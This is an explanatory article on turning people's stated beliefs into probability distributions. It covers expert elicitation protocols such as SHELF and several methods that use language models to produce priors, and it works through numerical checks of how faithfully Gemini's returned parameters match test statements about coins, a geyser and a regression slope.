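# Turning stated beliefs into probability distributions with language models

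## What is a subjective probability distribution, and how do experts normally give one?

People often know something useful about a quantity that nobody has yet measured, such as the share of the vote a candidate will win or the benefit of a new drug, but they can usually express it only in words. To calculate with that knowledge, a statistician needs a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the values the quantity might take. Turning a person's knowledge into a distribution is called elicitation. Since the 1960s and 1970s, this has mostly been done through a structured interview between an expert and a skilled interviewer. More recently, researchers have begun to give people's statements to a language model and ask it for the distribution.

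A subjective probability is one person's degree of belief, so two people who know different things can hold different subjective probabilities without either making a mistake. Most people first learn probability as a frequency, where the chance of a six is the share of sixes in an endless run of throws. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertain Judgements*, a survey of elicitation by statisticians and psychologists, argue that this definition fails for one-off questions. In their example, a timber company asks an expert how much wood a new species of tree will yield on its land. The site has its own altitude and geology, and no other site matches it, so there are no repetitions to count.

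### A coin of unknown bias

A coin that may be bent has some bias θ, the share of heads it would give in the long run. The bias is fixed, so uncertainty about it comes only from ignorance. The next flip, however, would be uncertain even to someone who knew θ exactly. Elicitation deals mainly with the uncertainty that comes from ignorance.

The Beta distributions are a convenient family for beliefs about θ. Each is a curve over the range from 0 to 1, with height proportional to

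θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1).

The parameters a and b are positive numbers that together determine one curve, Beta(a, b). Its mean is a/(a+b). For a given mean, a larger a+b represents a firmer belief. Beta(1, 1) is flat, treating every bias as equally likely. Someone who says only "I think it's fair" could mean either Beta(5, 5) or Beta(50, 50), which both centre on one half but have standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.05 respectively.

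Quantiles describe the same curve in terms a person can answer questions about. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. For Beta(5, 5), the 50% quantile, or median, is 0.5. The 25% and 75% quantiles, called quartiles, are about 0.39 and 0.61, so a person with this belief would think the true bias equally likely to lie inside or outside that range. The central 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.79.

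Now suppose the coin gives k heads in n flips. The distribution that held before the flips is the prior, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior by multiplying it by the probability of the observed result at each value of θ. That probability is proportional to θ^k × (1−θ)^(n−k). The exponents add:

θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1) × θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k) = θ^(a+k−1) (1−θ)^(b+n−k−1).

The result is another Beta distribution, Beta(a+k, b+n−k). Updating adds the k heads to a and the n−k tails to b, so the prior's parameters act roughly like counts of flips the person has already seen.

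Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, works through an example with 8 heads and 2 tails. A Beta(1, 1) prior gives a Beta(9, 3) posterior, which peaks at 0.8, the observed share of heads. A Beta(5, 5) prior gives a Beta(13, 7) posterior, which peaks at 0.667, so the same ten flips lead to noticeably different conclusions. With 800 heads in 1,000 flips, the two peaks would be 0.800 and 0.798, and the choice of prior would hardly matter. This is why statisticians tend to use formal elicitation only when data are scarce and someone knows a good deal about the subject.

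### How a facilitator works with an expert

Experts can't usefully answer a direct request for a and b, and they don't have a finished distribution in mind to report. According to O'Hagan and colleagues, people form probability judgements when they are asked for them, and the context of the question affects the answer. Protocols therefore fix what the facilitator asks and in what order.

One such protocol is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of templates and software that the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. It is meant for groups but needs only trivial changes for a single expert. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) illustrates it with a workshop he ran in July 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. Five experts judged how common long-term illness would be among people aged 85 and over in 2035.

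The experts spent the morning training, doing a practice elicitation and reviewing a dossier of the evidence, which keeps people from relying on whatever they remember best. At 14:15 they began work on the quantity itself by defining it. The definition has to be unambiguous so that all the experts answer the same question. They estimated X, the percentage change in the rate of illness per thousand people, rather than the number of illnesses directly, because good data already existed for the 2012 rate and the future population.

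Each expert then privately writes down a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator tests each bound by asking the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just beyond it. The expert keeps the bound if they think the report must be wrong, and moves it outwards if the value seems possible after all. Next, the expert gives the median, the value that X is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and then the quartiles, which divide the range on each side of the median into two equally likely parts.

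At this stage the expert supplies every number, because a number from the facilitator would act as an anchor, pulling the expert's answer towards it. O'Hagan tested this on people attending his courses. He asked for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered the questions in each order. On average, those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities to both.

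SHELF also offers a "roulette" method, in which the expert builds a rough histogram by placing counters in about ten bins. Experts find this easy, but people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see, and they are tempted to arrange the counters in a pleasing shape. The SHELF guidance therefore recommends quartiles or tertiles (which divide the range into three equally likely parts) over roulette.

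Three quantiles don't determine a full distribution, so software finds the member of a family, such as the normal, gamma or Beta, whose probabilities come closest to the expert's. In an example from the user guide to the SHELF software, two experts agree on a median of 30 and quartiles of 25 and 40 for the percentage of voters who will choose a candidate. A Beta distribution scaled to the range from 0 to 100 has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally cannot match three quantiles exactly. The fitted curve gives a probability of 0.283 to values below 25, where the experts had said 0.25. It also gives a probability of 0.05 to values below 15.2, though the experts had not specified a probability for that range.

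The facilitator shows the experts what the fitted curve implies and asks whether they accept it. If they do not, they revise their judgements or try another family of distributions. In the 2014 workshop, the first fit was a Student-t distribution, which is symmetric, and the group rejected it because their belief was lopsided. The replacement was a lognormal curve starting at −2%. The facilitator pointed out that this made any fall of more than 2% impossible. The experts thought that was unrealistic in principle, but they kept the curve because it was good enough.

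This feedback step matters because quartiles fix only how much probability lies in each of four broad regions. The distribution family determines the shape within those regions, including how far the tails stretch, and it is a mathematical convenience that the expert didn't ask for. Only the expert can say whether these additions are acceptable. Feedback also lets people notice that they don't believe what their own answers imply, which is fairly likely if they formed those answers a few minutes earlier.

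With several experts, SHELF has them discuss their individual judgements and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. Two other leading protocols, Delphi and Cooke, combine the experts' separate distributions with a formula, which statisticians call pooling. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see summaries of each other's answers. The Cooke protocol adds questions whose answers the facilitator knows, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. O'Hagan concludes that nobody can yet say which protocol captures experts' beliefs best, because a proper trial would need many real experts, assigned at random, to judge many quantities.

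### Overconfidence

Experts' intervals are often too narrow. O'Hagan reports that in studies that asked for 95% intervals, coverage (the share of intervals that contained the true value) was below 95% and perhaps as low as 65%. He suggests that people who have just given a best estimate may stay too close to it, and that people introduced as experts may feel they should sound precise. Some of the shortfall may come from the choice of questions rather than from overconfidence. Researchers who pick questions from almanacs may favour surprising facts, and then even sensible 95% intervals will miss more than 5% of the time.

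Another explanation is that people cannot tell 95% from "almost sure". O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow, a trip of 33 minutes in usual traffic. He first asked some for a journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others for a time they were almost sure of not exceeding. In both groups, these first answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but if the result holds up, the 95% attached to such an interval means very little. This is his main reason for describing uncertainty with quartiles, and for using the outer bounds only to get people to consider a wide range of values.

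### Faithful and accurate

Low coverage can therefore occur because the expert's belief is too narrow, or because the expert reports a reasonable belief badly. Separating these causes requires two standards. A distribution is faithful if it matches what the person believes and has said, even if those beliefs are wrong. It is accurate if it matches the world.

Suppose a woman examines a coin and says she is almost certain that its probability of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Beta(200, 200) represents her statement faithfully, since it puts about 95% of its probability in that range. But the coin is bent and lands heads four times in five, so the distribution is very inaccurate. If the elicitation had instead returned Beta(80, 20), which centres on 0.8, the distribution would be accurate but unfaithful, because it gives almost no probability to the range she was nearly certain of. It would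 still score better on future flips than Beta(200, 200), so a good predictive score is not evidence that a distribution represents the speaker's belief.

Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan (2005), in *Statistical methods for eliciting probability distributions*, judge an elicitation by how faithfully it represents what the person believes, not by whether the belief is objectively true. They acknowledge that the only way to find out what a person believes is to ask, which is itself an elicitation, so there is no independent record to check the result against. The problem eases when the person has stated numbers, because a difference such as that between 0.283 and 0.25 is easy to see. A belief stated only in words such as "fairly confident" offers no such check, and people differ in the numbers they attach to such words.

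### Where a language model comes in

Careful elicitation takes experts and facilitators a lot of time, which is the usual argument for using a machine. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, so it can respond to a written instruction. The user can ask for numbers in a fixed format in that instruction. In August 2025, for example, Huang told Google's Gemini 2.5 to reply with only two labelled values, a and b.

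What the numbers mean depends on the model's task, which may be to translate a person's belief. Huang gave Gemini a short statement from a speaker who believed a coin was fair and was "quite confident" of it, and the model returned Beta(5, 5). He had written down beforehand roughly what each description should produce, in this case equal values of a and b well above 1, so this part of his experiment is a small test of whether the model translates beliefs faithfully.

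A language model may also replace the expert. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) used language models to produce priors for simple medical prediction models, such as one that uses home sensors to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1-32B to guess a mean and a standard deviation for the weight of each measurement, then checked whether the resulting priors improved predictions. This tests accuracy but not faithfulness to an expert's beliefs, because no expert stated any.

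A mixed use lies between these, in which the model adds its own knowledge to what a person has said. Capstick and colleagues allow for this by letting the prompt include an expert's remarks alongside the task description. The result may well be more accurate than the expert's own belief, but it no longer represents that belief alone, and the returned mean and standard deviation don't show how much came from each source.

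In practice, the uses are hard to separate. Huang presents his method as a way to translate context into distributions, but he also describes a model's training text as a substitute for expert knowledge. In another of his tests, the prompt describes the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, with shorter waits around 55 minutes and longer ones around 80, both with "moderate" variability. The prompt gives no figure for the variability, and Old Faithful is a standard example in statistics, so a model asked only to translate the description may supply a figure based on what it has learned about the geyser.

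## How does a language model turn a description into a distribution?

The simplest way to get a distribution from a language model is to name a family and ask for its parameters, as Huang did with the coin. Other methods ask for less, such as one plausible number or a choice between two values, and use a formula to build the distribution. Some ask for more, up to a complete statistical program. Each method limits which beliefs the distribution can represent.

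*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) includes a description by someone who can see that a penny is bent, and so is pretty sure it isn't fair, but can't tell which side it favours. A language model that gives only the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a and b, can't express this belief, however well it understands the description. The distribution over the penny's chance of heads needs two peaks, one on each side of 0.5, and no Beta curve has that shape. If a and b are equal and above 1, the curve peaks at 0.5, the value the speaker thinks is wrong. If they are equal and below 1, it rises towards 0 and 1, as though the penny almost always landed the same way up.

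### Asking for parameters in a fixed format

In Huang's coin test, Gemini returns two numbers and a program puts them into the Beta formula. The model doesn't have to produce the curve itself, and any two positive numbers give a valid distribution.

For beliefs with more than one peak, Huang proposes a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions:

p(z) = α₁ N(z; μ₁, C₁) + … + α_K N(z; μ_K, C_K).

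Here z is the unknown quantity, or a list of several. Each of the K components has a weight α, a mean μ and a covariance matrix C, which records how widely the quantities vary and how strongly they vary together. With a single quantity, C is the variance. The penny belief could be a mixture of two components with equal weights, means of 0.3 and 0.7, and standard deviations of 0.1. Its density at 0.5 would be about a quarter of its density at either peak.

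The sum is a valid distribution only if the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and if no covariance matrix implies a negative variance. A neural network's raw outputs can be any numbers, so Huang's design converts them. The weights go through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each raw score and divides by the total:

αₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

For instance, raw scores of 0 and 0.4 become weights of 0.40 and 0.60. The means need no conversion, because any number can be a mean.

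For each covariance, the model supplies a Cholesky factor L, a triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal, and the program computes C = LLᵀ. The variance in any direction v is then vᵀLLᵀv, which is the squared length of Lᵀv and so can't be negative. For a single quantity, L is the standard deviation. Each component has a total probability of 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the mixture's total probability is also 1.

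These steps guarantee a valid distribution, but not a correct reading of the description. A mixture centred on 0.9 would also pass them. A Gaussian mixture with enough components can approximate almost any density, but someone has to choose the number of components beforehand. Normal curves also extend without limit in both directions, so about 0.1% of the penny mixture's probability falls on impossible biases below 0 or above 1.

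Huang's experiment was simpler than this design. For the Old Faithful prior, he asked Gemini for two weights that sum to 1, two means and two positive standard deviations, so he relied on the prompt instead of softmax to make the weights sum to 1. The model's output can still violate these constraints, and Huang suggests adding checks that catch impossible values.

He also considers two more flexible designs. In a normalising flow, the model would supply the parameters for a chain of reversible transformations that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one, though it may be hard to keep the transformations reversible. With an energy function, the model would describe the curve's shape without using any family of distributions. The total probability would then generally differ from 1, and the constant needed to correct it is usually too hard to compute.

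### Letting the model choose the family

A prompt that names the distribution family settles part of the answer in advance. *LLM-BI* (Huang, 2025) instead has Gemini 2.5 choose both the family and its parameters. The prompt contains the belief, a list of four families to choose from (normal, half-normal, uniform and exponential) and a template for the reply. A half-normal is the right-hand half of a normal curve centred on zero. In a more ambitious version, the user describes the whole problem in one passage, and the model must also return the likelihood, which specifies how the parameters give rise to the data.

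One test belief is about the slope of a straight line. The speaker strongly believes that the slope is positive, guesses 1.5 or 2, and thinks it very unlikely to exceed 10. None of the four families can express all of this. The half-normal and the exponential exclude negative values but are highest at zero. A normal distribution can peak near 2 but always gives some probability to negative slopes, and a uniform distribution has no peak. A gamma or lognormal distribution would fit, but neither is one of the four, so the model has to leave out part of what the speaker said. Gemini chose a normal distribution on one run and an exponential on another.

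When there are values to fit, a formula can determine the family instead. *Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, 2026) presents a tool in which language-model agents search published papers for values of a scientific parameter. The user enters the parameter's name, description, unit, field of application and any physical limits. The paper's example is the maximum temperature for photosynthesis in maize in Central Europe, with limits of 30°C and 50°C.

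The tool weights the values it finds by their relevance. It then picks a distribution family using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In the example, the result is a normal curve centred on 40.5°C with a standard deviation of 3.2, cut off at the two limits and based on six sources. The user describes what to look for but states no belief about the value, so the distribution summarises the literature and should be judged on its accuracy. Süli and colleagues tested the tool on 24 parameters, using models that anyone can download and run.

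### Combining the answers to many prompts

A model may return different numbers when a user rewords the same request. Capstick and colleagues build this variation into AutoElicit. They write one text that gives the language model its role and another that sets out the task. A language model rewrites each text ten times, and they pair every version of one with every version of the other to get 100 prompts. In each prompt, they ask for a mean and a standard deviation for the weight of each measurement. In one example, they explain that a positive mean suggests a positive correlation with the outcome and a smaller standard deviation indicates higher confidence.

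For each weight θ, the 100 replies give 100 pairs of a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ. Capstick and colleagues combine them in a mixture:

p(θ) = π₁ N(θ; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π₁₀₀ N(θ; μ₁₀₀, σ₁₀₀²).

They draw the shares πₖ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which here treats every set of positive shares that add up to 1 as equally likely. If m is the weighted average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

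Σ πₖσₖ² + Σ πₖ(μₖ − m)².

The σₖ² terms reflect the uncertainty given in each reply, and the (μₖ − m)² terms reflect how much the replies' means differ. Suppose half of the replies, by share, have a mean of 1 and the rest have a mean of −1, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mixture then has a standard deviation of 1.12, more than twice that of any single reply. The extra spread shows how sensitive the model is to wording, not how unsure an expert is.

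Each reply describes a single peak, but the mixture can take almost any shape if the replies vary enough. An expert might believe that a measurement has a strong effect but not know in which direction, as with the bent penny. The mixture would show this only if some replies picked one direction and some the other.

For the urinary tract infection task, Capstick and colleagues added three sentences of expert knowledge to the task description. They told the model that people who have had more infections are more likely to have another, and that people with an infection wake more during the night and use the bathroom more. These sentences give the direction of each effect but not its size, so the model has to supply the size. If the sentences are added before the rewriting step, the model also rewords them.

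A mixture preserves disagreement, which other ways of pooling can remove. Huang prefers to combine several people's priors with the logarithmic pool, which raises each density to a power equal to its weight and multiplies the results. With equal weights, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(8, 2) combine into Beta(5, 5), which peaks at 0.5, where both original densities are low. An equal mixture would keep both peaks. Huang prefers the logarithmic pool mainly because it gives the same posterior whether the group pools its priors before or after updating them on shared data.

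### Reading a distribution off numerical answers

Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, give the model some text and a few data points and have it write the next number, rather than asking it for a mean or a standard deviation. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Sampling from these probabilities can give a different number each time, and the sampled numbers together form a distribution. In most experiments the researchers drew 50 numbers for each prediction, which is enough to estimate the median reasonably well but not the tails. If the model gives a range of values a 1% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 draws will fall in it.

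If the user can see the token probabilities, the curve can also be calculated directly. The probability that a number y lies between 1.0 and 1.1 is roughly the probability that the model writes "1", then a decimal point, then "0":

P(1.0 ≤ y < 1.1) = p("1") × p("." after "1") × p("0" after "1.").

If these probabilities were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the product would be 0.06. Dividing by the width of the interval, 0.1, gives a density of 0.6. Further digits give narrower intervals and a finer curve. Each number in the prompt ends with a marker, so the model can also mark the end of a number. Without the marker, the probability of 12 would include the probabilities of 120 and 1,200, which begin with the same digits.

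The model can predict several quantities, such as the temperature on each of the next 50 days, separately, or it can add each answer to the prompt before predicting the next. Adding the answers captures how the temperatures are related, but the joint distribution then depends on the order of the predictions.

Because nobody chooses a family of distributions, the curve can be lopsided or have several peaks. A description goes in the text before the numbers. In one test, Requeima and colleagues told the model that the numbers were January temperatures in Montreal, and in another that they were share prices that would fall to zero on day 30. They used six open models from the Mixtral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 series and mainly measured predictive accuracy.

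A prediction of the next observation can leave out much of what a speaker believes. Someone who is sure a penny is fair and someone who thinks it is bent, but equally likely to favour heads or tails, both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next flip. To tell these beliefs apart, we have to prompt the model for the penny's bias. Even then, the spread of the model's answers may not match the confidence the speaker expressed, because the model learned its token probabilities by predicting text.

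*Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) applies a related idea to the correlation between two variables. The method builds a prior from the model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write out the prior's parameters.

### Asking which of two values is more plausible

Many people find it easier to compare two values than to put a number on either. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, infer a whole distribution from such choices. They assume that the person or model answering has a belief with density p, and chooses x over x′ with probability

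P(x over x′) = p(x)^(1/s) / [p(x)^(1/s) + p(x′)^(1/s)].

This is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, and s measures how noisy the answers are. When s is 1, a value twice as plausible as the other is chosen two times out of three. As s shrinks, the more plausible value is chosen more often.

The winning values don't follow p themselves. When two implausible values meet, one of them still has to win, so the winners tend to be too widely spread. Mikkola and colleagues derive an exact correction. If q is the density of the winners, and the candidates come evenly from the whole range, then

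slope of log p(x) = τ(x) × slope of log q(x).

The factor τ(x) is positive and varies with x. It depends only on s and the ratios p(x′)/p(x), which a neural network can estimate from the choices. A second network, of the kind used to generate images, learns the slopes for the winners. The corrected slopes at every x determine the density, because the total probability must be 1.

In simulations the method recovered rings, crescents and separate clusters, so it can represent the two peaks of the penny belief. But it needs many answers, and the simulations used 1,000 comparisons for each dimension. Mikkola and colleagues also tried it with the language model Claude 3 Haiku in place of an expert, using 220 comparisons between Californian houses with eight features, and compared the result with real housing data. This tested the accuracy of the model's own beliefs. To translate a person's statement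 instead, one would put the statement in the prompt and ask the model which value fits it better.

The spread of the result also depends on the value assumed for s, because the choices determine only the difference between log p(x) and log p(x′) divided by s. Doubling the assumed s doubles every inferred difference, which divides a normal curve's standard deviation by about 1.4. In the extreme case, where a model never varies its answers, its choices show only which values it ranks as more plausible. That ranking can't distinguish a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 from one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10.

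### Writing a whole program

In Domke's method, the user describes the problem in plain words, lists the available data and names the quantity to predict. The language model sketches a modelling strategy and then writes a prior and a likelihood as a program in Stan, a language for Bayesian models. A Stan program can define almost any density, including one with a peak on each side of 0.5 for the bent penny.

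The same description can lead to many different programs. Domke generated 1,024 for most problems with Llama-3.3-70B, discarded those that did not compile and ran the rest on the data. If t is the description, x the data, m a program and z the quantity of interest, the final distribution is a weighted average over programs:

p(z | x, t) = Σ w(m) p(z | x, m), where w(m) is proportional to p(m | t) × p(x | m).

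Here p(m | t) is the probability that the language model writes program m given t. The marginal likelihood, p(x | m), is the probability that program m assigns in advance to the data x. Programs with a higher p(m | t) already appear more often in the sample, so each sampled program needs only its marginal likelihood as a weight.

This weighting lets the data influence how the method interprets the description. Suppose a speaker says only "I think it's fair", and the model writes programs with Beta(5, 5) and Beta(50, 50) priors equally often. For Domke's coin data of 14 heads in 20 flips, the marginal likelihoods are 0.064 and 0.044, so the weights move from 50:50 to 59:41 in favour of Beta(5, 5), the weaker belief. The flips are poor evidence of what the speaker meant, yet they change the weights of the two readings. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict well. To represent the speaker's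 belief before the flips, one would average the programs' priors without weighting them by the data.

Domke tried three descriptions of the coin with the same 20 flips and judged from the plots that the posteriors reflected the differences between the descriptions. This is an informal check of faithfulness, and the flips also shaped each curve.

Programs also suit estimates that combine several uncertain quantities. *Introducing Squiggle AI* announces a tool that writes programs in Squiggle, a small language for calculating with distributions, so users don't need to know the language. To estimate what a charity spends per person, a user might describe its budget and the number of people it reaches, and the program could divide the first distribution by the second. The user can see the stated assumptions in the code. Squiggle does not support Bayesian inference, so the program does not update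 those assumptions on data.

### Turning pieces of evidence into a forecast

Forecasting systems often start from a collection of articles and reports instead of one person's statement. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model each piece of evidence separately, without showing it the rest, and asks what that piece implies about the answer. The model does not make a forecast. For a numerical question, it returns a value and a set of labels, such as whether the source measures the target directly and whether the evidence is strong or weak. Fixed tables turn the labels into a standard deviation.

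The standard deviation starts at 8% of the item's scale for a direct measurement, 18% for an indirect indicator and 45% for anything else. Each further label multiplies it by a factor, such as 0.85 for strong evidence or 1.20 for weak evidence. The result can be as low as the 3% minimum for a recent and reliable direct measurement from a top source, or about 30% for a weak indirect indicator from a poor source.

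A formula then combines the evidence with a prior, which comes from historical data if they exist and otherwise usually from a separate call to the model. The prior and each piece of evidence are normal curves. In the basic version of the update, the posterior's precision (1 divided by its variance) is the sum of the precisions of these curves, and its mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision. Suppose the prior has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A strong report of 110, with a standard deviation of 3, and a weak report of 80, with a standard deviation of 30, give a posterior with a mean of 108.9 and a standard deviation of 2.9. Without the weak report, the mean would be 109.2, so the user can see that this report lowered it by only 0.3.

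For questions where several options may be true, the tables assign strong support a probability of 0.85 if the option is true and 0.15 if it is false. At full weight, this multiplies the odds by 5.7 and raises a 30% probability to 71%. The formula assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten articles quoting one report would count the report ten times. To prevent this, the model also labels each item's source, and the program keeps one item per source.

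One limit of the normal curve is that the posterior's spread depends only on the input standard deviations, so contradictory evidence doesn't widen it. With a prior centred on 100, equally reliable reports of 80 and 120 give the same forecast as two reports of 100. A person who read the two conflicting reports would probably become less certain. The fixed tables let users inspect every number, but they give "strong" the same value whoever uses the word. Chen and colleagues test accuracy by scoring the forecasts against the correct answers.

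LEAP reads its quantiles off a finished curve, but a system that asks a model for quantiles directly has to build the curve afterwards. Suppose the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 20, 30 and 50. Software can fit a distribution from a chosen family to them, as SHELF does, or spread the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles. The second method puts 40% of the probability between 20 and 30 and 40% between 30 and 50, which is twice as wide, so the density halves abruptly at 30. The remaining 20% lies below 20 or above 50, and the software's author must decide how far those tails extend.

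### Finding out what the model itself believes

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, also obtain distributions from a language model, but they aim to find GPT-4's own prior rather than a speaker's belief. For a coin, they start with an arbitrary chance of heads, such as 0.3, and simulate ten flips. They show GPT-4 the result and ask it to estimate the chance of heads by imagining another 100 flips. They use its answer as the chance of heads for the next ten simulated flips, and repeat the process for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains.

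The method works if the model behaves like a Bayesian. Suppose GPT-4 has a prior p(h) for the chance of heads h, and answers by drawing a value from its posterior p(h | d) after seeing flips d. If the current value of h follows the prior, the simulated flips have the probabilities p(d) that the prior implies. The next answer h′ then has the distribution

Σ p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′),

where the sum runs over all possible results d. The prior therefore reproduces itself from one round to the next, and the chains settle into it whatever their starting value. The assumption behind this argument does not always hold. When Capstick and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo updated by Bayes' rule, its answers were roughly consistent with the rule on a diabetes dataset but not on a heart disease dataset.

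GPT-4's chains settled on a U-shaped distribution, with most of the probability near 0 and 1. That may describe what GPT-4 assumes about coins, but it would badly misrepresent a person who thinks a coin is fair. Huang contrasts the question "What does the LLM believe?" with his aim of helping users formalise their beliefs.

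## Do the returned parameters say what the text said?

Huang published his test statements along with the parameters that Gemini 2.5 returned in August 2025, so anyone can check how well his prompts put a user's beliefs into numbers. For each clause of a statement, a reader can calculate how much probability the returned distribution gives to the values that clause describes. The coin's true bias doesn't matter, because this only tests whether the distribution matches the statement.

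In the published examples, the centre of the model's distribution usually matched the centre described in the text. Models were less accurate on the spread and on limits such as "very unlikely to be greater than 10". Some of these errors came from the model, but others were unavoidable because the speaker gave no figure or the prompt offered no suitable distribution family.

### The coin statements

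The easiest of Huang's statements is "I have no information about the coin. Any bias is equally likely." Gemini translated it exactly. It returned Beta(1, 1), the flat curve, which is the only Beta distribution that makes every bias equally likely.

The speaker who was "quite confident" that the coin was fair got Beta(5, 5). The centre is right, but the confidence is doubtful. When a and b are whole numbers, the probability that Beta(a, b) gives to biases below x equals the chance of at least a heads in a+b−1 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability x. For Beta(5, 5) and x = 0.4, that is the chance of five or more heads in nine flips:

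0.1672 + 0.0743 + 0.0212 + 0.0035 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.267.

The curve is symmetric, so biases above 0.6 are as probable as biases below 0.4, which leaves 1 − 2 × 0.267 ≈ 0.47 for the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Someone with this belief thinks the bias is slightly more likely than not to lie outside that range, and that there is a one in five chance that the coin lands heads less than 30% or more than 70% of the time. To put 90% of the probability between 0.4 and 0.6, a and b would both have to be about 33.

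Huang had expected values far above 1, and he describes Beta(5, 5) as "moderate" confidence, equivalent to having seen four heads and four tails. Eight flips would leave most people well short of "quite confident". But whether Beta(5, 5) matches the statement depends on what counts as fair. If the speaker would call any bias from 0.3 to 0.7 fair, Beta(5, 5) gives an 80% probability that the coin is fair. Huang wrote the statement himself as a test case, so there is no separate speaker who could clarify what "fair" meant.

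A third speaker called the coin "strongly biased towards heads" and was "very certain" that it wasn't fair and that it landed heads most of the time. Gemini returned Beta(18, 2), which fits "very certain" because it puts the probability of a bias below one half at about 4 in 100,000. That probability equals the chance of at least 18 heads in 19 flips of a fair coin, which is (19 + 1)/2^19.

"Strongly" is harder to check. Beta(18, 2) has a mean of 0.9 and gives a 58% probability that the coin's chance of heads is above 0.9. A speaker who meant three heads in four would object. Beta(15, 5), which has a mean of 0.75, fits the words about as well, since it gives less than 1% probability to a chance of heads below one half. After the 8 heads and 2 tails in Huang's test, the posterior mean would be 0.87 with Beta(18, 2) and 0.77 with Beta(15, 5).

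This is difficult partly because a statement about a coin can describe both how biased the coin is and how confident the speaker is that it's biased. In Huang's pooling test, a "weak suspicion" that the coin "might be slightly biased" became Beta(1.6, 1.4), which is so flat that large biases are nearly as plausible as slight ones.

### The geyser description

Gemini copied the figures in the description of Old Faithful exactly, giving the two components of the mixture means of 55 and 80 minutes. It gave the shorter waits, described in the text as "slightly less common", a weight of 0.4 and the longer waits a weight of 0.6. This makes the longer waits one and a half times as common. Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would arguably fit "slightly" better, but Gemini correctly gave the shorter waits the smaller weight.

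Both standard deviations came back as 6 minutes. The text supports making them equal, because it describes both patterns as having a "similar, moderate level of variability". But it gives no figure. The 6 came from Gemini, and anything from 3 to 8 would fit the text. The mixture gives a 12% probability to a wait between 62 and 73 minutes. That probability would be 1% with standard deviations of 3 minutes and 18% with 8. At 10 minutes the lower peak almost disappears, so the phrase "two distinct patterns" rules out much larger values.

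Huang calls 6 a reasonable interpretation of "moderate", and it may well be, though Gemini could also have recalled it from the geyser data.

The mixture also omits the speaker's hedges. The speaker says the shorter waits "seem to be centered" around 55 minutes, which suggests some doubt about the centre. A mixture with fixed means cannot represent that doubt. Widening the component would not represent it properly either, because the width already describes how much waits vary from one eruption to the next.

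### A slope that is positive and probably below 10

The statements in *LLM-BI* set more conditions. Huang gave Gemini 2.5 a speaker's beliefs about a straight line, y = α + βx, with random error of standard deviation σ. The speaker thought the slope β was positive, "around 1.5 or 2" and "very unlikely" to exceed 10. One run returned Normal(2, 1), with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. An earlier run returned Exponential(0.5), with density 0.5 × e^(−0.5β) for positive slopes.

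Under Normal(2, 1), a slope of 10 is (10 − 2)/1 = 8 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a higher slope is about 6 in 10^16, which is smaller than anyone means by "very unlikely", even though people disagree about what the phrase means. A speaker who chooses 10 as the limit probably also takes a slope of 5 or 6 seriously, but Normal(2, 1) assigns only 0.13% probability to slopes above 5.

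Exponential(0.5) does better on this clause. It gives slopes above 10 a probability of e^(−5), or 0.7%, and excludes negative slopes. However, its density is highest at zero, where it is 2.7 times the density at 2. It also gives slopes below 0.5 a probability of 22%. Huang defends the choice on the grounds that its mean is 2, which matches the speaker's best guess. A best guess can be a mean, but someone who guesses 1.5 or 2 is unlikely to think 0.1 more plausible than either.

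The table compares both answers with Gamma(3, 1), which has density proportional to β² × e^(−β) and was not among the options in the prompt.

| What the speaker said | Normal(2, 1) | Exponential(0.5) | Gamma(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly believes the slope is positive | 2.3% below zero | 0% below zero | 0% below zero |
| Best guess is 1.5 or 2 | Peak at 2 | Peak at 0, mean of 2 | Peak at 2, mean of 3 |
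| Very unlikely to exceed 10 | 6 in 10^16 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Gemini could not have satisfied all three clauses with a different normal distribution. If "very unlikely" means 1%, a normal curve centred on 2 needs a standard deviation of 8/2.33 = 3.4, which gives negative slopes a probability of 28%. The other three available families don't fit either, because none of them is both limited to positive values and peaked above zero, which is a very common shape for a belief about a positive quantity.

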